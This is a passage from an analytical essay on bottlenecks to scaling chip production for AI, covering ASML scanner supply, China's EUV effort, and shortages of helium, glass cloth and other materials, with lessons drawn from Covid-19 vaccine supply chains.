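Patel thinks ASML will be the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He expects its output to grow from about 70 scanners in 2026 to a little over 100 by 2030, which would give chipmakers about 700 in total. At three and a half scanners per gigawatt, they could make chips for 200 gigawatts of data centres a year if they made no other chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 52 gigawatts a year by then, and Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space. Other AI companies, phone makers and computer makers would need chips too.

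Some of this has already happened. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders in April 2026 that the company would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means", but in October he said supply would fall short in 2027 and 2028. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment to constrain its expansion.

One reply to Patel is that each scanner can process more wafers. In 2025 most customers bought a model that handles 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A model due in early 2027 will handle up to 260, and ASML sells upgrades for machines already in factories. Patel left out such improvements to keep his calculation simple. If the 700 scanners averaged 150 wafers an hour instead of 75, his ceiling would rise to about 400 gigawatts.

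Chipmakers can also use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. ASML planned to ship about 130 of the most advanced type in 2026, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). These machines can't print the finest lines in one exposure, but engineers can print every second line, then the rest in the gaps. This takes more steps and masks, and the second set of lines has to fit precisely between the first.

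Patel accepts that chipmakers may do this if computing becomes valuable enough, but he thinks the chips would be much worse than their raw speed suggests. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so a large AI model has to be spread over more of them, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Repeated patterning is even less useful for a pilot line developing an EUV process, because the wafers would go through different steps and have different faults.

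The supply chain can also grow when customers pay for it. Patel said suppliers had been slow to expand partly because they didn't believe demand forecasts. ASML has since planned to reach 110 scanners a year by 2028, two years earlier than Patel expected, and may add about a dozen more. Fouquet says Zeiss is not limiting output. Even so, building 110 a year from 2028 would raise the number of scanners in use in 2030 only to about 750, because most of them will come from earlier years or from output Patel had already counted.

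AI companies' demand for chips makes scanners scarcer for an AI-directed development effort. The effort would have to outbid chipmakers who can earn money from them immediately.

### China's attempt to copy the machine

China can't buy EUV scanners because of US and Dutch export controls, so it is trying to build its own. A team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The team included former ASML engineers, who reverse-engineered the company's machines. Huawei had been trying to recruit such engineers since at least 2020, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

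TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) reports that the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but that 2030 is more realistic. These accounts all rely on a Reuters report with unnamed sources. James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that the prototype had still not made any chips by August 2026. In October a Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

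If China's EUV effort produces its first working chips in 2030, it will have taken about ten years from the start of recruitment, even with experienced engineers, parts from older machines and proof that the design works. Patel says ASML has sold EUV scanners for about a decade and that mass production with them began only around 2020. Copying may have saved China years of research, but making thousands of precise parts work together is still slow. An effort with ASML's cooperation could probably move much faster because it would have complete drawings and access to the same suppliers.

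China has made more progress with DUV scanners. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that a state-owned company has begun mass production and plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. According to her source, the machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. So even with a simpler machine, a well-funded rival needs years to go from a working design to producing it in large numbers.

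### A ramp-up before the ramp-up

Anyone who wants hundreds of complete lines may first have to help ASML make more scanners, which itself takes successive rounds of building and testing. ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but the first part will not open before 2029. In those 28 months or more, an existing pilot line could finish nine 90-day rounds. Starting with the few lines available and adding others later would usually make sense, because engineers may have solved much of the problem before the extra scanners arrive.

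The light source shows how long the successive rounds can take. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, ASML's early demonstration equipment had sources of about 10 watts in 2007. Cymer's sources delivered up to 11 watts while exposing wafers in 2012, and about 40 watts in a 2013 demonstration. The first machines in a later series had 125 to 150 watts, still too little for mass production. Patel puts today's figure at about 500 watts. The measurements aren't strictly comparable, but the source clearly took many years to become powerful enough.

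Several teams, including Cymer in the United States and Gigaphoton in Japan, worked on the light source at the same time and tried two ways of making the light. Development was still slow, although a few teams are a weak test of what hundreds of trials could do. The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex claims more than 15 watts two years after it was founded, but expects to need another three to five years to sell the technology. It seems to measure the light where the tin emits it, before the mirrors absorb some of it, which makes its source look stronger than the early Western ones.

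The high-aperture scanner is going through a similar process. ASML recorded the first two sales in 2024, and Intel has since exposed more than a million wafers with them. But Intel and Samsung do not plan to use the machines in mass production until 2028, and TSMC does not plan to until 2030 or 2031.

AI could still speed up scanner production considerably. Suppliers could test many mirror coatings at once on small samples, and robots could do some of the work of scarce specialists. But a full-size mirror still has to go back and forth between polishing and measurement until its shape is right.

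Suppose ASML builds 110 scanners in 2028 and then increases its output by 30% a year. It would pass 1,000 a year in 2037, when a 10% share would be enough to give 100 new development lines a scanner each. If it doubled output every year instead, it would get there in 2032. Either way, a company that needs a new chip process before 2030 will have to share a scanner.

### Industries without a single supplier

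Most industries don't depend on one company for a machine this hard to build. Several firms make the furnaces and coating equipment for solar cells, which is partly why TOPCon could spread through dozens of Chinese factories in two years. Battery makers can choose among suppliers of mixing and coating machines, and chemical companies can buy standard pumps, vessels and sensors. Even in chipmaking, several companies sell machines that etch wafers or add layers to them, and many simpler chips don't need EUV.

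Machines with several suppliers can also be slow to arrive. A few companies compete to make large gas turbines for power stations, yet Patel says Google was paying deposits in 2026 for turbines it would need in 2028 and 2029. A company planning hundreds of pilot lines should check the delivery time of every major machine, including those that many firms sell.

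## Materials and consumables that many lines would compete for

Several pilot lines can take turns on one scanner, but they can't take turns with a consumable, because the first line uses it up. If each line needs an amount s of a material every month, and a company can buy an amount S, then

number of lines ≤ S ÷ s

When a process needs several materials in fixed proportions, the one that runs out first limits how many lines can run. Suppose a vaccine maker can buy 600 reactor bags, 300 filters and 40 kilograms of lipids a month, and each line uses six bags, two filters and one kilogram of lipids a month. It has enough bags for 100 lines and enough filters for 150, but enough lipids for only 40. To run more lines, it has to find more lipids or use less per line, because adding bags, robots or computing power won't make up for the shortage.

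### A hundred trials or a hundred factories

This limit is more serious for larger lines. Rapidus plans to start 25,000 wafers a month in its full factory. A pilot line at 1% of that volume would start 250 a month, or ten batches of 25, and use roughly 1% of the factory's photoresist, gases and chemicals. A hundred such lines would therefore use about as much as one full factory.

Helium is a good example because it is scarce and chip factories use it in many steps. In Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*, Danish Faruqui, who runs the consultancy Fab Economics, puts use at about 240 litres of liquid helium per 2-nanometre wafer. The figure is probably for litres of gas, which is what the table assumes. A litre of liquid helium becomes about 0.75 cubic metres of gas, so if the figure were for liquid, a factory of Rapidus's planned size would use 54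 million cubic metres of gas a year, more than a quarter of world output.

| | Wafers a month | Helium a year | Share of world output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot line | 250 | 720 m³ | 0.0004% |
| A hundred pilot lines, or one factory | 25,000 | 72,000 m³ | 0.04% |
| A hundred factories | 2.5 million | 7.2 million m³ | 4% |

Pilot lines use more gas per wafer than a factory does, because machines need gas for purging and leak tests even when they process few wafers. Suppose a fifth of a factory's gas use depends on the number of machines and the rest on the number of wafers. A pilot line with a tenth of the machines and 1% of the wafers would then use 2.8% as much gas, and a hundred such lines would use as much as 2.8 factories. That is still modest for an industry with many factories. Material shortages are therefore a much stronger objection to numbering-up than to running many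 trials.

### Why a small order can go unfilled

Minimum orders can leave even a small line short of materials. Suppose a supplier won't mix less than 20 litres of a new photoresist, and a trial uses 0.2 litres (2 millilitres on each of 100 wafers). A hundred lines testing different settings with the same resist would use exactly one minimum order. If each line tested a different resist, the company would have to buy 2,000 litres and waste 99% of it.

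The supplier's chemists would also have to make and purify a hundred formulations. Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, by common estimates, and nearly all EUV resist. A company that wanted to test a hundred EUV resists would depend on a few firms' laboratories.

Suppliers also tend to serve their biggest customers first. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that in the shortage of late 2026, manufacturers and buyers were seeking contracts of up to five years, with 25% to 30% paid in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Electronics manufacturers set up memory 'war rooms'* describes smaller electronics firms contacting hundreds of brokers and buying as few as five or 12 chips at a time. Memory chips aren't consumables, but a start-up with one pilot line could have the same trouble buying a scarce gas. A company with a hundred lines would order as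 much as a factory does, so putting the lines under one owner is an advantage.

Changing suppliers also takes time, because a factory has to qualify the new material. In early 2019 a faulty batch of photoresist spoiled enough wafers at TSMC to cut its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. A pilot line can take more risks because nobody is waiting to buy its wafers. But if engineers switch resists halfway through a programme, they can't easily tell whether a later change in yield comes from the recipe or the resist.

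Spare pilot lines could speed up the search for a good supplier by testing ten new ones at once, but they could not shorten tests of ageing. In a common reliability test, engineers run chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, however many chips they test.

### Bags, filters and lipids for vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, dozens of new vaccine lines needed the same supplies in the same months. Many grew cells in disposable plastic bags so they did not have to clean and sterilise a steel tank after every batch. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) quotes an executive at ABEC, a bag maker, who said in May 2021 that the company was delivering in 16 to 18 weeks, but that many customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months for bags.

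The lipids in mRNA vaccines were also scarce, because nobody had made such vaccines on a commercial scale before. Bown thinks that in October 2020 US officials could not have predicted this shortage. The United States tightly controlled much of the supply of filters, tubing and bags, and the journalists Martell and Rocha reported in 2021 that other countries were rushing to find substitutes.

The US government gave vaccine makers priority under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. A company with a priority-rated contract had to place rated orders with its own suppliers, which had to do the same with theirs. Each supplier had to fill rated orders before ordinary ones, and the law protected it from claims by customers whose orders it could not fill on time as a result.

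Patients who needed other medicines also suffered. Catalent, a contract manufacturer, had to break its agreement to bottle Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, and the drug's maker announced a supply disruption in December 2020. Bown says the number of other contracts broken this way is unknown. *Government Action Creates a Ripple Effect on Supply Chain*, from the engineering society ASME, also attributes scarcity elsewhere in the medical supply chain to the act.

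After refusing a priority rating in July 2020, even Pfizer had trouble getting supplies, perhaps because its rivals' orders came first. It asked for help and received a rating that December.

A priority rating changes who gets a scarce material without adding to the supply. The ratings may even have slowed new supply, because suppliers could not charge more for rated orders and so had less reason to expand. The government did pay some suppliers directly, including $32 million to Cytiva in October 2020 to make more bags and other supplies. In June 2021 it removed the ratings from three vaccines that the FDA had not authorised, but the freight news site FreightWaves wrote that the shortage itself was probably the real problem.

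AstraZeneca's plan to use the same equipment and consumables in 20 plants around the world added to the pressure on supplies. This helps keep a vaccine consistent, but it made all the plants depend on one supplier, Pall, which other vaccine makers also needed. A company that copied one standard pilot line a hundred times would take the same risk.

Suppliers eventually added capacity, and demand for Covid-19 vaccines fell. By 2023 many drug makers had more bags and filters than they needed and were cutting their orders.

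### Neon and quartz

Two later shortages did much less damage. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped production at two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which DUV scanners need for their lasers. Prices rose many times over, but no major chip factory is known to have closed for lack of neon. Chipmakers had stocks, and some had found other suppliers or learned to use less after a price rise in 2014. New producers in China and South Korea then replaced much of the lost supply.

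In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene stopped work at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Mines there supply most of the quartz pure enough for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon for wafers. The two mining companies began to restart within weeks, and crucible makers used their existing stocks in the meantime.

### Three years without enough glass cloth

Stockpiles don't last through a shortage of several years. An AI chip sits on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the computer. Large substrates can warp when heated and break their fine wiring, so manufacturers reinforce them with a cloth of glass fibres that barely expand. They call the cloth T-glass, after the Japanese company Nittobo's product.

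Demand for Nittobo's T-glass cloth overtook its capacity in the second half of 2024, according to ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"*. By early 2026, prices had risen 20% to 30%, and laminates, the copper-covered sheets made with such cloth, took more than 20 weeks to arrive, up from the usual eight to ten (Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*). In August 2026, laminate makers were still telling investors, as they had for nearly three years, that the supply of glass cloth was limiting their sales (Toyo Keizai's *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*).

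Apple's size as a customer was not enough to solve its shortage. MacRumors' *Apple Struggling With Key Material Shortage as AI Chips Drain Supply* (2026) reports that Apple sent staff to a Japanese maker of substrate materials in autumn 2025 and asked Japanese officials for help. Apple also tried to qualify a Chinese cloth maker, but progress was slow.

ZDNet Korea reports that the market research firm Prismark put Nittobo's capacity at 500,000 square metres in early 2026 and its rivals' combined capacity at 300,000 to 350,000. That gives Nittobo about 60% of total capacity, yet Tom's Hardware puts its share of supply at roughly 90%. The figures may not measure the same thing, but much of the gap probably comes from qualification, because the largest AI companies were accepting only Nittobo's cloth. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) counts new capacity as effective only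 after the maker has raised its yield and customers have approved the cloth. The S in the formula is therefore the supply that customers will accept, which can be much less than what suppliers can make.

Customers have good reason to be strict, because the cloth is deep inside the substrate and nobody can replace a bad piece after assembly. Suppose the cloth in a $30,000 processor costs $10, and a lower grade costs half as much. If the lower grade causes one more processor in 1,000 to fail, the average loss is $30 per processor, six times the $5 saved.

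Nittobo will need years to supply much more cloth. It has to melt the glass in special electric furnaces at 1,600 to 1,700°C, spin it into yarn and weave the yarn into an extremely thin sheet. It is tripling capacity at one plant, but the extra cloth won't reach customers until mid-2027. In November 2026 it decided to spend another 20 billion yen (about $127 million), and it plans to have 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). Nittobo has some reason to be cautious, since its earlier expansion for 5G equipment missed expectations until AI demand made up the shortfall, according to Toyo Keizai.

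*High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that the shortage is unlikely to end before the close of 2027. This matters for pilot lines that develop new ways of packaging chips, but not for those that test bare wafers.

### Helium and rare earths in late 2026

Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers. They also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its tiny atoms escape through holes too small for other gases. On 28 February 2026, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that produced about 30% of the world's helium. Production stopped two days later, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments. Helium prices rose by 40% to 100% within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

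Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By late March, an executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of parts for chip equipment, said the shortage was affecting production at his company and others (Reuters, 2026, *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*). Japan's largest industrial gas supplier then announced average price rises of more than 30% from July (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China moves to build helium reserve*), and China temporarily banned exports. Asian buyers turned to the United States instead (Yu, 2026, *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*).

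Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported on 6 November that about 30% of helium supply was still cut off. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, had restricted deliveries. But a chemist Marketplace interviewed had not heard of any company shutting down its plants.

One reason may be that the world had spare helium before the war. Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium* puts capacity at about 207 million cubic metres a year and demand at about 176 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, capacity would be 144 million, 18% less than demand. Helium is also a small part of a chipmaker's costs, so chipmakers can probably outbid many other users.

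Higher prices increase helium supply less, because producers collect it as a by-product of natural gas. Algeria could produce 50 million cubic metres a year but produced only 11 million in 2025, because its liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants ran below 40% of capacity. Qatar's recovery also depends on its LNG exports, which in September were less than a quarter of their pre-war average (The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026)). Exports fell in October but rose somewhat in November, when nine of Ras Laffan's 14 production lines showed activity, the most since the war began, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal.

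Rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets of many motors, were a political risk. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the export controls it had announced in October 2025, but only by 60 days, to 10 January 2027. That is shorter than one 90-day round on a chip line. The commentator Powell, in *Ever heard of Fluorspar?*, reads the short extension as a warning. He also argues that growing Chinese demand could reduce exports of tungsten hexafluoride and the fluorine gases that chipmakers use for etching and cleaning. That would hurt factories in other countries, but it is a forecast, not a documented shortage.

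### Stocks, recycling and substitutes

Stockpiling against shortages costs less for a pilot line than for a factory. A line running at 1% of factory volume uses in a year what the factory uses in less than four days. A company planning a hundred such lines could buy a year's supply of most materials in advance for about what one factory spends on them in a year.

Stockpiling doesn't work for every material. Photoresist degrades in storage, and shipping containers can keep helium liquid for only 35 to 40 days. A long-term helium reserve needs special storage, and the US government sold its reserve in 2024.

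Recycling lowers s and leaves S unchanged. If a factory recovers 80% of its helium, it needs only a fifth as much new gas, so the same supply can serve five times as many factories. Engineers have to install the recovery equipment first, so recycling helps most when they have prepared for a shortage.

Substitutes are usually slower or worse. Neon could replace helium for cooling, but a physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much. A substitute that touches the wafer may also change the process, and engineers would then have to repeat some trials.

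### Plentiful minerals and scarce refined products

Binder argues that natural resources alone would not prevent an industrial explosion. He says minerals could support an economy far larger than today's, and only oil would run seriously short. Mining is about 1% of output, so if it took ten times as much effort, producing the same total output would take 109 units of effort instead of 100. That would slow growth slightly but not stop it.

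Shortages of helium and glass cloth don't contradict this. Algeria alone has reserves of 1.8 billion cubic metres of helium, more than nine years of world output, and the ingredients of glass are common. But the equipment to extract or refine these materials has been scarce, and so have suppliers that customers trust. An economy can build up both, but not immediately. A delay of two or three years hardly matters to a forecast about decades of growth, but it is longer than the 72-week programme of twelve rounds.

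Binder's method also makes shortages of specialised products hard to see. His input-output tables assume fixed proportions, as the formula S ÷ s does, but they divide the economy into only 402 industries, so a product as specialised as T-glass is grouped into a much larger category. He does expect fierce competition for machines and higher prices early in the boom. Forethought, introducing an interview with him, describes raw-material scarcity as not "a hard barrier", though it could still cause delays.

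The two views could conflict if production methods keep changing, as Binder expects. Each new process may need materials that nobody yet produces in quantity, and customers would have to qualify those materials too. The automated economy he describes doubles in about a year, while Nittobo's latest plan would take about 26 months to double its capacity. Robots could probably build the furnaces faster than that, but chipmakers would still want to test the cloth.
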